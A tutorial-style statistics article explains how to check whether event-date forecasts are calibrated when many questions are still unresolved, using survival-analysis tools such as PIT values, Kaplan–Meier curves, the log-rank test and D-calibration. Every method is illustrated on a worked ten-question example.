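# Checking the calibration of event-date forecasts when many outcomes are still open

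## What is a calibrated date forecast, and how do open questions distort the check?

A date forecast gives the probability that an event, such as the signing of a treaty or an AI system gaining a particular ability, will have happened by each of a range of future dates. A forecaster is calibrated if about one in ten of the events they gave a 10% chance of happening by some date do happen by that date, and the same agreement holds at every other probability. Calibration is easy to check once every event has happened, but much harder while many are still pending, because the events that happen first are not a fair sample of the whole set.

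The tools for this situation come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies the time until an event. *An Introduction to Deep Survival Analysis Models for Predicting Time-to-Event Outcomes* (Chen, 2024) traces the field back to seventeenth-century life tables. Missing dates were a problem from the start. John Graunt's London table of 1662 used records that gave causes of death but not ages, so Graunt largely guessed the ages. Much of the later work is medical, but its terms, such as patient, death and survival, can be applied to any event with a date.

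### A forecast, a cutoff and an open question

Suppose that on 1 January 2020 a forecaster gives a new bridge a 10% chance of opening to traffic by the end of 2020, 30% by the end of 2021, 55% by the end of 2022 and 95% by the end of 2025. These are points on the forecast distribution F, where F(t) is the probability the forecaster gives to the event happening by date t. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by date t. At the end of 2021, F is 0.30 and S is 0.70.

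Suppose someone checks the forecast on 31 December 2021. That date is the cutoff, and the value of F on that date, here 0.30, is the cutoff level. If the bridge has opened, the question is resolved and its event date is known. If the bridge is still closed, the question is open, and the checker knows only that the opening date is after the cutoff.

Statisticians call this kind of partial knowledge right censoring. Haider, Hoehn and colleagues (2018), in *Effective Ways to Build and Evaluate Individual Survival Distributions*, give the example of a patient who is still alive when a five-year study ends. She may live another day or another twenty-five years, so the study gives only a lower bound on her survival time.

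### The probability integral transform

Event dates from different questions are hard to compare directly because one event may take months and another decades, as the forecaster may have predicted. The usual solution is to replace each date with F(event date), the probability that the forecast gave to the event happening by then. This is called the probability integral transform, or PIT value. If the bridge opens at the end of June 2021, and the forecast gave a probability of 0.20 that it would open by then, the PIT value is 0.20.

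When the forecasts are right, PIT values are uniform: they are equally likely to land anywhere between 0 and 1. The proof is short. Let T be the event date and U = F(T) its PIT value. Choose any level u between 0 and 1, and let $t_u$ be the date on which F reaches u. Since F rises with time, U is at most u exactly when the event happens by $t_u$. Therefore

$$P(U \le u) = P(T \le t_u) = F(t_u) = u.$$

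Only the middle step requires the forecast to be correct, because it replaces the true probability with the forecaster's, F. A quantity that falls at or below u with probability u, for every u, is uniform by definition. The result does not depend on the shape of F, so a checker can pool PIT values from forecasts about a bridge, a treaty and a vaccine.

The proof requires that F have no jumps, so it doesn't hold for a forecaster who puts a fifth of the probability on a single day. Flat stretches are allowed, as Simonsen and Waagepetersen (2025) point out in *A-calibration*. F must also eventually rise to 1. If a forecaster thinks there is a 15% chance that the bridge never opens, F levels off at 0.85, and the PIT value for that question can't be higher than that.

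The way a histogram of the PIT values departs from uniformity helps show what is wrong with the forecasts. If a forecaster sets dates too late, events happen while F is still low, and the values cluster near 0. If the dates are too early, F is already high when the events happen, and the values cluster near 1. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) associates such triangular histograms with bias. Forecasts that are too narrow often produce a U shape, because too many events fall before or after the short span of dates that the forecaster considered likely. Forecasts that are too wide produce a hump in the middle. A flat histogram is necessary but not sufficient for the forecasts to be right. The paper describes several flawed forecasters whose histograms look flat.

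Most papers in the survival literature reverse this scale by evaluating S, not F, at the event date. Both are uniform under a correct forecast, as *Toward Conditional Distribution Calibration in Survival Prediction* (2024) notes, since one is 1 minus the other, but their bins run in opposite directions. In the scheme of Haider and colleagues, the bin from 90% to 100% holds the patients who died earliest, when S was still high. On the F scale, those patients fall between 0 and 0.10. The directions are easy to confuse. The same preprint describes patients with S between 0.5 and 1 at death as having lived at least the median time, when they actually died before it. Simonsen and Waagepetersen define the transform with S but run their test on 1 − S, which is F. Every PIT value below is on the F scale, so a low value means the event came early relative to the forecast and a high value means it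 came late.

### Ten questions, four of them resolved

Take ten invented questions from one forecaster, all with the same cutoff. Four events have happened by then and six have not.

| Question | State at the cutoff | Cutoff level, F(cutoff) | PIT value, F(event date) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | resolved | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| B | resolved | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| C | resolved | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| D | resolved | 0.50 | 0.35 |
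| E | open | 0.10 | above 0.10 |
| F | open | 0.20 | above 0.20 |
| G | open | 0.30 | above 0.30 |
| H | open | 0.40 | above 0.40 |
| I | open | 0.50 | above 0.50 |
| J | open | 0.60 | above 0.60 |

The cutoff is the same date for every question, but the cutoff levels differ because the forecaster expected some events sooner than others. The forecaster gave question E a 10% chance of resolving by that date and question J a 60% chance.

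### The naive check

The obvious check is to set the open questions aside and test the four PIT values in hand. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test is suitable for this. It compares the share of values at or below each level with the share expected under a uniform distribution, and its statistic is the largest gap between the two. This comparison suits a small set better than a histogram does. Gneiting and colleagues consider a cumulative plot of the PIT values adequate for small samples, and they recommend histograms when there are many values and the departures from uniformity are slight.

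Even a perfect forecaster will show some gap. In *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications*, Valentin (2026) draws repeated samples of ten from a perfectly calibrated model and finds that the resulting curves vary widely. By chance, the model sometimes looks overconfident and sometimes too cautious. He therefore treats a calibration check as a hypothesis test that either accepts or rejects, with a controlled rate of false rejections.

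The size of such a test is the chance that it rejects a calibrated forecaster, and its power is the chance that it rejects a miscalibrated one. A 5% critical value is the gap that a calibrated forecaster would exceed one time in twenty, so a test that uses it correctly has a size of 5%. Size comes first in judging a test, because a test that rejects nearly everybody has high power but is useless. A size far below 5% is also a problem, because it usually means the test has less power.

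Of the values for the four resolved questions, a quarter lie at or below 0.05, where a uniform distribution would put 5%, so the gap is 0.20. Half lie at or below 0.12 (a gap of 0.38), three quarters at or below 0.22 (0.53), and all four at or below 0.35 (0.65). The largest gap, 0.65, exceeds the 5% critical value of 0.624 for four values, so the test rejects uniformity, with a p-value of about 0.035. All the values are on the low side, and the natural reading is that the forecaster sets dates too late.

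### Why the rejection proves nothing

The critical value of 0.624 applies to four PIT values that could each have landed anywhere between 0 and 1, but each of these was capped at its question's cutoff level. Question A's cutoff level is 0.20, so its event had to happen while F was at or below 0.20 to be in the sample. If the event had been heading for a PIT value of 0.70, question A would still be open and the naive check would have left it out. The same is true of B, C and D with their own cutoff levels, so the check includes only PIT values at or below those levels, however good or bad the forecasts are.

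It is possible to say exactly what a calibrated forecaster's resolved questions should look like. Write c for the cutoff level. Provided that the choice of cutoff had nothing to do with the outcomes, a PIT value that is uniform on 0 to 1 becomes, once we know that the question has resolved, uniform on 0 to c:

$$P(U \le u \mid U \le c) = \frac{u}{c} \quad \text{for } u \le c.$$

Its average is c/2. That is 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.25 for A, B, C and D, or 0.175 overall. The four observed values average 0.185, so the events that looked suspiciously early came, if anything, slightly later than a calibrated forecaster's resolved events would on average. The naive check in effect compared them with 0.5, the average over the full range.

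If a calibrated forecaster's four resolved questions had these cutoff levels, the naive check would reject the forecaster about 73% of the time, even though it is nominally a 5% test. It rejects whenever the highest PIT value is at or below 0.376, because the gap there is then at least 0.624. The PIT values for A and B can never exceed 0.376, while C's stays at or below it with probability 0.94 and D's with probability 0.752, so all four do with probability 0.94 × 0.752, or about 0.71. The check also rejects when three of the values are at or below 0.126, which adds about two percentage points.

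The naive check gets worse as more questions resolve. If no cutoff level is above 0.5, every visible PIT value is at most 0.5, so the gap is always at least 0.5. The critical value falls to 0.483 at seven resolved questions, so with seven or more the naive check rejects every forecaster, whatever the dates are.

Statisticians who model medical data meet a very similar problem. *Predictive Assessment and Comparison of Bayesian Survival Models for Cancer Recurrence* (Suorsa and Vehtari, 2026) reports that plots of PIT values always indicate a poor fit when the data contain censored times and the analyst has not modelled the censoring or otherwise dealt with it. The paper advises against using the plots in that situation.

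### What to do with the six open questions

The ceilings cause the problem, so one repair is to divide each PIT value by its cutoff level. The four values become 0.25, 0.40, 0.55 and 0.70, which should be uniform on 0 to 1 if the forecaster is calibrated. The largest gap is now 0.30, well below 0.624, so the test no longer rejects calibration.

This version has the right size, but it ignores the questions that fail to resolve, which hold much of the evidence for dates set too early. If the forecaster had sixty open questions instead of six, each with a cutoff level of 0.60, the forecasts would imply about 37 events by the cutoff. Only four would have happened, which is overwhelming evidence that the dates were too early. Yet the four rescaled values would be the same as before, and so would the verdict. Chen makes a related point about discarding patients who have not yet had the event, since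 they may differ from the others in ways that explain why it has not happened.

The check therefore has to include the open questions, but they have no PIT values. Making values up does not work, because the result then depends on which values the checker chooses. If the checker pretends that all six open events happened at the cutoff and enters the cutoff levels as PIT values, the largest gap for the ten values is 0.40. This is just below the critical value for ten, 0.409, so the test narrowly fails to reject the forecasts as too late. If the checker instead assumes that none of the six events will ever happen and enters a 1 for each, the gap is 0.60, and the test clearly rejects the same forecasts as too early.

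The censoring time of an open question is a lower limit on the event time. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* (2024) notes that S at the unknown event date must therefore be lower than S at the censoring date. On the F scale, this means the PIT value must lie above the cutoff level. Question J, still open at 0.60, is therefore evidence that one event did not come early, which counts against any claim that all of this forecaster's events happen earlier than forecast. Question E is much weaker evidence because it rules out only the first tenth of the range.

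A valid check must use each open question up to its cutoff level and no further. Question E belongs in the comparison for levels up to 0.10, as one of the ten questions whose event could have happened by then and did not. Above 0.10 it must drop out, because nobody knows whether its event would have come at 0.15 or at 0.95. Question J stays in up to 0.60. The Kaplan–Meier estimator makes this adjustment step by step, and other tests account for open questions in different ways. None of them can check calibration above 0.60 on these data, since no question in the set has a higher cutoff level. The forecaster's later dates can't be checked until more time has passed.

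## How does a Kaplan–Meier check work?

The Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958, estimates what share of a group is still waiting for an event at each point in time, even though some members drop out of view before their event. It breaks the wait into steps, one for each moment at which an event occurs. At each step the analyst counts the cases at risk, meaning those still under observation and still without the event, and finds the share of them that get past that moment. The curve is the product of these shares:

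$$\hat S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t} \frac{n_i - d_i}{n_i}$$

The $t_i$ are the event times, $d_i$ is the number of events at $t_i$, and $n_i$ is the number of cases at risk just before $t_i$. A censored case, such as a question that is still open, counts towards every $n_i$ until it drops out and towards none after that.

To check forecasts, the checker runs the same calculation on PIT values instead of dates. A resolved question enters as an event at its PIT value, and an open question enters as censored at its cutoff level. Fernández and Gretton (2018), in *A maximum-mean-discrepancy goodness-of-fit test for censored data*, justify the switch by noting that F only ever rises. The event date and the cutoff therefore fall in the same order on the F scale as on the calendar. The checker then tests whether the right-censored values come from a uniform distribution. For a calibrated forecaster,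 the share of PIT values above any level u is 1 − u, so the Kaplan–Meier curve should follow a straight line from 1 down to 0.

### The curve for the ten questions

The table goes through the ten questions in order of PIT level. The last column is the value that calibration predicts.

| Level u | What happens | At risk just before | Curve just after | 1 − u |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | A resolves | 10 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
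| 0.10 | E drops out | 9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.12 | B resolves | 8 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| 0.20 | F drops out | 7 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 0.22 | C resolves | 6 | 0.66 | 0.78 |
| 0.30 | G drops out | 5 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| 0.35 | D resolves | 4 | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| 0.40 | H drops out | 3 | 0.49 | 0.60 |
| 0.50 | I drops out | 2 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | J drops out | 1 | 0.49 | 0.40 |

Question A resolves while all ten questions are at risk, so the curve falls to 9/10. Question E drops out at 0.10, leaving eight at risk when B resolves, so the curve falls to 0.90 × 7/8 = 0.79. The next two events multiply it by 5/6 and then by 3/4.

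The drops get larger, from 0.10 at the first event to 0.16 at the fourth, although each comes from a single event. Fernández and Gretton write the estimator in a form that shows why. Each question starts with a weight of 1/10. When a question leaves without an event, its weight is split equally among the questions still at risk. E's weight goes to the eight remaining questions, so B has a weight of 0.1125 when it resolves. By the time D resolves, it also has shares from F and G, and its weight is 0.164.

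Passing the weight on like this assumes that the questions that drop out would have turned out like the ones that stay. On the PIT scale, this is reasonable for a calibrated forecaster, whose PIT values all share one distribution. The assumption also requires cutoff levels to be unrelated to how wrong the forecasts are; otherwise the curve is biased.

### How large is the gap?

The curve lies below the line after all four events, by 0.05, 0.09, 0.12 and 0.16. A curve below the line means that events come earlier than forecast. To judge whether 0.16 is a large gap, the checker needs a standard error, and the usual one comes from a formula that the epidemiologist Major Greenwood published in 1926:

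$$\widehat{\text{Var}}\big[\hat S(u)\big] = \hat S(u)^2 \sum_{i:\,u_i \le u} \frac{d_i}{n_i(n_i - d_i)}$$

The sum comes from taking logarithms, which turn the product of shares into a sum. Each term is the approximate variance that one step adds to the logarithm of the curve, and multiplying by the square of the curve converts the total back to the original scale. For the four events,

$$\frac{1}{10 \cdot 9} + \frac{1}{8 \cdot 7} + \frac{1}{6 \cdot 5} + \frac{1}{4 \cdot 3} = 0.146.$$

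The square root of 0.146 is 0.38, and multiplying by 0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.19. The gap of 0.16 is about 0.84 standard errors. A rough 95% interval for the true share of PIT values above 0.35 runs from 0.12 to 0.86, which includes the calibrated value of 0.65 and most other possible values. More than half of the sum of 0.146 comes from the last event, when only four questions were at risk.

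Greenwood's formula estimates the uncertainty from the data. For a test, it makes more sense to calculate how much the curve would vary if the forecaster were calibrated. This gives a standard error of 0.17 at the same point, and the gap is still less than one standard error. The naive check, which left out the six open questions, rejected calibration with a p-value of 0.035. With those questions included, the evidence that events come early is very weak.

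The critical values of the ordinary Kolmogorov–Smirnov test do not apply to the Kaplan–Meier curve. Each step of the curve depends on which questions dropped out before it, so the estimator is not a sum of independent terms. Fernández and Gretton note that standard results fail for this reason, and that a central limit theorem for the estimator came much later than the ordinary one. They also warn that using the curve in a standard test can produce the wrong false-positive rate. Testing the largest gap anywhere on the curve requires critical values that allow for the censoring. These are stricter than the usual 1.96 standard errors because the test selects the largest of several gaps.

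### Where the curve stops

No event occurs between 0.35 and 0.60, so the curve stays flat at 0.49 while the calibrated line keeps falling and crosses it at about 0.51. At 0.60 the curve is 0.09 above the line. This gap is also very weak evidence that events come late, because J is the only question at risk above 0.50.

The curve ends at 0.60. The remaining weight of 0.49 belongs somewhere between 0.60 and 1, but the data do not show where. Today's data would be identical whether the six open events all happen on schedule or never happen. Extending the flat line past 0.60 and comparing it with 1 − u therefore produces a growing gap that is unrelated to the forecasts.

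Suorsa and Vehtari describe this mistake in a medical setting. In one of their plots, the model's predictions run to about 60,000 days, or 165 years, ten times further than the observations. They argue that a tail longer than the data doesn't show that a model fits poorly, and they recommend extending the plot at most 20% beyond the last observation.

They also warn about patients who join a study late. These patients had already survived until they joined, so counting them as at risk from the start makes early survival look better than it was. The same can happen with forecasts if a checker adds a question only because its event has still not happened when F has reached 0.25. That question could never have shown an event below 0.25, so it should join the count at 0.25, not at 0.

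### From a curve to a count

The Kaplan–Meier curve gives a different result at each level. A single-number check compares how many events have happened with how many the forecasts imply. This comparison uses the hazard, the rate at which an event happens at a given moment if it has not happened already. Adding up the hazard from the start to date t gives the cumulative hazard, which equals −ln(1 − F(t)). At the event date, the cumulative hazard is −ln(1 − U), where U is the PIT value. Statisticians call this the Cox–Snell residual.

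When the forecasts are right, U is uniform, and so for any positive x

$$P\big(-\ln(1-U) > x\big) = P\big(U > 1 - e^{-x}\big) = e^{-x}.$$

This is the exponential distribution with mean 1. For an open question with cutoff level c, the residual is censored at −ln(1 − c). *Model Diagnostics for Censored Regression via Randomized Survival Probabilities* (Li, Wu and Feng, 2019) describes the usual way to check censored residuals, which is to apply Kaplan–Meier methods to them, convert the result to a cumulative hazard and compare it with a 45-degree line. This is the same check as on the previous pages, but on a stretched scale. At question D, for example, the residual is 0.43 and the estimated cumulative hazard is −ln 0.49 = 0.71, so the point lies above the line, which corresponds to the curve lying below 1 − u in the earlier check.

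The residuals are useful because their sum plays the part of an expected number of events. Take one question with cutoff level c. If the forecaster is calibrated, the chance that its event has happened by the cutoff is c. The residual stops growing at the event or at the cutoff, whichever comes first, and its average is

$$E\big[-\ln(1 - \min(U, c))\big] = \int_0^c \frac{P(U > v)}{1 - v}\,dv = \int_0^c \frac{1 - v}{1 - v}\,dv = c.$$

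The two averages are equal whatever the question's cutoff level. If the checker subtracts the sum of the residuals for all questions, resolved and open, from the number of resolved questions, the result should be zero on average.

For the four resolved questions the residuals are 0.05, 0.13, 0.25 and 0.43, which add up to 0.86. For the six open ones they are 0.11, 0.22, 0.36, 0.51, 0.69 and 0.92, which add up to 2.81. The expected number of events is therefore 3.66, against 4 observed.

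J contributes 0.92 expected events, even though the forecaster gave it only a 60% chance of happening by the cutoff, because the residual measures the risk a question has accumulated. A question that stays open for a long time accumulates a lot of risk, and one still open at a cutoff level of 0.95 would contribute 3.0 expected events. Questions that resolve early accumulate very little, and over many questions the two effects balance.

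Under this accounting, the expected number depends on when the events happened. If A, B, C and D had all resolved just before the cutoff, their residuals would add up to 1.78 and the expected number would be 4.59, more than the 4 observed. If they had all resolved immediately, the expected number would be 2.81.

### The one-sample log-rank test

The one-sample log-rank test compares the two numbers formally. Danzer, Faldum and Schmidt (2021), in *On Variance Estimation for the One-Sample Log-Rank Test*, describe it as the standard tool for cancer trials in which every patient gets the new treatment. These trials have no control group, so researchers compare the patients with a reference distribution, which commonly comes from past data on the standard treatment. In an example from *From Risk Sets to Martingales* (2022), a registry supplies a benchmark death rate for patients with the same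 diagnosis. The analyst calculates how many deaths the benchmark predicts among the patients still under observation and subtracts this from the number that occurred. In a check of forecasts, the forecaster's distributions replace the registry, and each question can have a different one.

With O for the observed number of events and E for the expected number, the classical statistic is

$$Z = \frac{O - E}{\sqrt{E}} = \frac{4 - 3.66}{\sqrt{3.66}} = 0.18.$$

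If a forecaster is calibrated and the sample is large, Z follows the standard normal distribution, so a 5% test rejects calibration when Z is above 1.96 or below −1.96. A Z of 0.18 has a p-value of about 0.86, so the test shows no sign of miscalibration. This result is even closer to perfect agreement than the Kaplan–Meier curve was.

The ratio O/E estimates the hazard ratio, which is the true rate at which open events happen divided by the rate the forecast implies. Here it is 4/3.66 = 1.09, so events seem to arrive about 9% faster than forecast. But ten questions with four events are too few for a precise estimate. A rough 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 2.9, so events could be arriving at less than half the forecast rate or at nearly three times that rate.

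Normal approximations are unreliable with so few events. Danzer and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the denominator of Z. When events come late, E is large, so O − E is low and the estimated variance is high. This correlation skews Z to the right, so a test that uses √E tends to reject too seldom when there are fewer events than expected and too often when there are more. For date forecasts, this makes the test less likely to detect dates set too early and more likely to conclude that dates were set too late. The two errors can partly cancel, so a two-sided test may seem to have the right size even though the rejection rate in each tail is wrong.

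To fix this, they estimate the variance with a weighted average of O and E. Any weight fixed in advance works in large samples, and they choose the one that removes the correlation. For the ten questions, their formula puts a weight of about 0.25 on O and 0.75 on E, which leaves Z at 0.17. The choice matters only for a result near the critical value.

A more serious limitation is that errors in opposite directions can cancel in the test. Up to the level of 0.35, the ten questions produced 4 events, compared with the 2.84 implied by the forecasts. Above 0.35, they produced none, compared with an implied 0.83. The surplus and the shortfall partly cancel, so Z is close to zero even though the Kaplan–Meier curve, at its furthest below the line, was 0.84 standard errors away from it. Both differences are probably noise in a set this small, but in a large set the same pattern could keep the test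 from detecting badly shaped forecast distributions.

Fernández and Gretton note that the log-rank test is the most powerful test when the hazard ratio is constant, but that it can have low power when the ratio changes over time. Weighted versions of the test count early or late departures more heavily. They help only if the checker anticipates the kind of error, and they lose power against other kinds. A-calibration instead compares observed with expected events separately in each of several bins.

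Looking at both the curve and the count is usually sensible. The count is more likely to detect a forecaster who is consistently early or late, and the curve shows where on the scale the forecasts are miscalibrated.

### What survival papers call KM-calibration

In the survival literature, "KM-calibration" refers to a different check that does not use PIT values. The analyst averages the patients' predicted survival curves and compares the result with the Kaplan–Meier curve of their actual survival times. If the average predicted probability of surviving two years is 70%, about 70% of the patients should survive that long. *Conformalized Survival Distributions* credits the idea to Chapfuwa and co-workers in 2020 and describes the original version as a simple visual comparison of the two curves.

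Yanagisawa (2023), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Survival Analysis*, turns the comparison into a number with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. He divides the time axis into intervals. Let $p_i$ be the share of patients who have the event in interval i according to the Kaplan–Meier curve, and let $q_i$ be the share that the average prediction puts there. The score is

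$$d = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

which is zero when the two agree in every interval. The definition assumes that the Kaplan–Meier curve reaches zero by the end of the last interval, so that the $p_i$ add up to 1. That is a poor assumption for a set of mostly open questions. If the forecaster had made all ten forecasts on the same day, the Kaplan–Meier curve of the raw times would end at 0.60, because six of the ten events have not happened.

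*Conformalized Survival Distributions* makes three objections to the divergence. It is not a true distance, since swapping the two curves changes the result. With two intervals, observed shares of 0.5 and 0.5 and predicted shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give a score of 0.51, but exchanging the observed and predicted shares gives 0.37. The score can also become undefined when the average predicted curve falls to zero, and it is sensitive to outliers when that curve has a long tail. The paper replaces the divergence with the squared gap between the two curves, averaged over time up to the last observation:

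$$\text{KM-cal} = \frac{1}{t_{\max}} \int_0^{t_{\max}} \left(\hat S_{\text{KM}}(t) - \bar S(t)\right)^2 dt$$

Here $\bar S$ is the average predicted curve. This version does not require the Kaplan–Meier curve to reach zero. The paper proves that it is equivalent to checking calibration at each time with all patients in one group, then adding up the results over all times without the usual scaling for sampling error. Both versions are scores, not tests, so they have no critical value. As the benchmark for a good score, both papers use the score of a plain Kaplan–Meier curve predicted for every patient.

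KM-calibration is a natural check for patients with the same disease. Suttaket and Kok (2025), in *In-Training Multicalibrated Survival Analysis for Healthcare via Constrained Optimization*, explain that the Kaplan–Meier curve estimates a population's average survival curve, and a hospital may well want to know whether its model gets that average right. They warn that even for these patients, a model can match the whole population and be wrong about a minority within it. They therefore also require a match within each subgroup of interest, which works only if each subgroup has enough patients for its own Kaplan–Meier curve.

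A set of unlike questions has no such population behind it, and the average can hide large errors. Suppose a forecaster makes predictions about equal numbers of bridges and treaties. The true chance of an event within a year is 90% for each bridge and 10% for each treaty, but the forecaster gives every bridge the correct distribution for a treaty and every treaty the correct distribution for a bridge. The average predicted curve is still exactly right at every date, so the forecasts pass the KM-calibration check. The mistake is obvious on the PIT scale, because nine in ten bridges open while F is still at or below 0.10, which puts at least 45% of all PIT values in a range that should hold 10%.

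Raw times cause a further problem when the forecasts start on different dates. A recent question that is still open drops out of the Kaplan–Meier calculation early, and its weight passes to the older questions still at risk. If the recent questions are mostly about treaties and the older ones about bridges, the calculation in effect fills in the missing treaty dates using bridge dates. The PIT transform removes the difference between treaty and bridge times before pooling.

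## What does D-calibration do with open questions?

D-calibration, short for distributional calibration, sorts PIT values into equal bins and uses a chi-squared test to check whether the bins fill evenly. It spreads an open question's weight evenly over the PIT values the question could still take, which is the correct distribution if the forecaster is calibrated. The Kaplan–Meier estimator instead passes that weight to the questions still at risk.

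Haider and colleagues developed D-calibration for patients who want to know whether to believe the survival curve a model predicts for them. One patient's time of death isn't enough to check a curve, so the test pools the PIT values of many patients.

### Spreading one question over several bins

Each question carries one unit of weight. A resolved question puts the whole unit into the bin that contains its PIT value. An open question with cutoff level c could still resolve anywhere between c and 1, so its unit goes to the bins in that range. The weight it puts into the bin from a to b is

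$$w = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } b \le c \\[4pt] \dfrac{b - c}{1 - c} & \text{if } a < c < b \\[8pt] \dfrac{b - a}{1 - c} & \text{if } c \le a. \end{cases}$$

Haider and colleagues write this rule in terms of S. *X-CAL* (Goldstein, Han and colleagues, 2021), a paper on training survival models to be calibrated, gives the version in terms of F.

The formula is a conditional probability. The checker knows that the PIT value U is above c and wants the chance that it lies in the bin:

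$$P(a \le U < b \mid U > c) = \frac{P(a \le U < b \text{ and } U > c)}{P(U > c)}.$$

If the forecaster is calibrated, U is uniform, so the denominator is 1 − c and the numerator is the length of the part of the bin above c. The calculation also assumes that the cutoff is unrelated to the event date.

Question G, for example, is open at 0.30. With five bins of width 0.2, the first bin gets no weight. Half of the second bin, from 0.30 to 0.40, is still possible, so that bin gets 0.10/0.70 = 0.14. The other three bins get 0.20/0.70 = 0.29 each, and the four weights add up to 1.

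Haider and colleagues prove that if the forecasts are correct, the expected share of the total weight in each bin equals the width of the bin. For a single question with a fixed cutoff level, the proof is short. If the bin lies entirely below c, the event falls in it with probability b − a, and the question adds nothing if it stays open. If the bin lies entirely above c, the question can add weight only by staying open. That happens with probability 1 − c and adds (b − a)/(1 − c), so the average is again b − a. If the bin contains c, both routes contribute:

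$$(c - a) \cdot 1 + (1 - c) \cdot \frac{b - c}{1 - c} = b - a.$$

The published proof covers cutoffs that vary at random and assumes that the survival function falls strictly over time.

*On the calibration of survival models with competing risks* (2026) points out that D-calibration also assumes the event is certain to happen eventually. This assumption matters less when the check has a finite cutoff. If a forecaster assigns 15% to "never", a question whose event never happens simply stays open, and the three cases above still average b − a.

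### The ten questions in five bins

Haider and colleagues use ten bins. With only ten questions, each bin would have one expected unit, so the example uses five bins with two expected units each. This is still below the usual rule of thumb for chi-squared tests, which is at least five per bin.

| Question | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (resolved, 0.05) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
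| B (resolved, 0.12) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C (resolved, 0.22) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D (resolved, 0.35) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E (open at 0.10) | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| F (open at 0.20) | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| G (open at 0.30) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| H (open at 0.40) | 0 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| I (open at 0.50) | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| J (open at 0.60) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
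| Total, before rounding the weights | 2.11 | 2.62 | 1.29 | 1.99 | 1.99 |

With n questions, B bins and a total weight of $N_k$ in bin k, the test statistic is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{B} \frac{(N_k - n/B)^2}{n/B} = \frac{0.11^2 + 0.62^2 + 0.71^2 + 0.01^2 + 0.01^2}{2} = 0.45.$$

The test compares the statistic, 0.45, with a chi-squared distribution on B − 1 = 4 degrees of freedom. The 5% critical value is 9.49 and the p-value is about 0.98, so the forecaster passes easily.

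The fit is suspiciously good. If the chi-squared distribution were the right reference, a calibrated forecaster would have only about a 2% chance of getting totals this even. The log-rank test gave a p-value of 0.86 for the same ten questions.

### Six of the ten units come from the forecast

Only the weight from the four resolved questions is located where an event happened. The forecast being tested determined where the other six units went. This is clearest in the last two bins, from 0.6 to 1. Each totals 1.99, almost exactly the expected 2, but no question has a cutoff level above 0.60, so nobody has observed anything there.

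The open questions still add some evidence, because each one puts no weight in the bins below its cutoff level. In the earlier variation with sixty open questions, each at a cutoff level of 0.60, and the same four resolved ones, the first three bins would hold 2, 2 and 0 units and the last two would hold 30 each. The expected count is 12.8 per bin, so the statistic would be about 77, and the test would firmly reject the forecasts as too early.

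Spreading open questions across bins makes the test conservative, so it rejects a calibrated forecaster less often than the nominal 5% and may miss smaller departures from calibration. The chi-squared distribution describes bin totals when each question falls at random into a single bin. An open question instead adds a fraction to each bin, equal to the forecast probability that its PIT value will fall there. These fractions are correct on average, which is why the theorem holds, but they vary much less than real outcomes would.

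Question F's contribution to the bin from 0.6 to 0.8 shows how much variation disappears. If every event date were known, F would add 1 to this bin with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, so the variance would be 0.16. Under D-calibration, F adds 0.25 if it is still open at the cutoff, which has probability 0.8, and 0 otherwise. The average is still 0.2, but the variance is 0.01, one-sixteenth of what the chi-squared test assumes.

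Adding these variances over all bins and questions gives the average value of the statistic. For a calibrated forecaster with these ten cutoff levels, the average is 1.71. It would be 4 if all ten PIT values were known, which is the case the critical value of 9.49 is based on. As long as few questions have cutoff levels in the last bin, the average is roughly the number of bins times the mean cutoff level. In a ten-bin test of young forecasts with a mean cutoff level of 0.10, the statistic would average about 1, but the critical value would be based on an average of 9.

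This can hide strong evidence against the forecasts. Suppose none of the ten events had happened by the cutoff. If the questions are independent, the forecasts give this outcome a probability of only 1%, the product of the ten values of 1 − c. The one-sample log-rank test would reject the forecasts as too early (Z = −2.14), but D-calibration would not reject them (statistic = 3.93, p = 0.42).

Haider and colleagues acknowledge that the usual 5% rate of false rejections would apply without censoring, but that censoring smooths the bins and raises the p-value. Simonsen and Waagepetersen attribute a loss of power to this treatment of censored cases and designed A-calibration to avoid that loss.

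Because of this bias towards passing, a rejection deserves more trust than a pass. With enough data, the test can still reject strongly. *The C-index illusion* (2026) reports that D-calibration rejected all seven of the survival models it reproduced, one of them with a p-value of about 10<sup>−136</sup>. That p-value was calculated on the same data used to fit the model, and it assumes that censoring was unrelated to the outcome.

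### Drawing a random value instead

The checker can easily restore the missing variation by drawing one random number, uniformly between the cutoff level and 1, and treating it as the open question's PIT value instead of spreading the question over several bins. Li and colleagues propose this method on the S scale, where the draw lies between 0 and the value of S at the censoring time. *Parametric modal regression for right-censored positive responses* (2026) uses the F version, in which a case censored at c gets a draw between c and 1. Statisticians often call the result a randomised PIT value.

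For a calibrated forecaster, the unknown PIT value of an open question is uniform between c and 1. Replacing it with a uniform random draw from that range leaves the full set of values uniform between 0 and 1. The checker can then use any ordinary test for fully observed values, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test with its standard critical value, and the false-positive rate will be correct. Li and colleagues also convert the values to a normal scale, which makes very small or very large ones easier to see.

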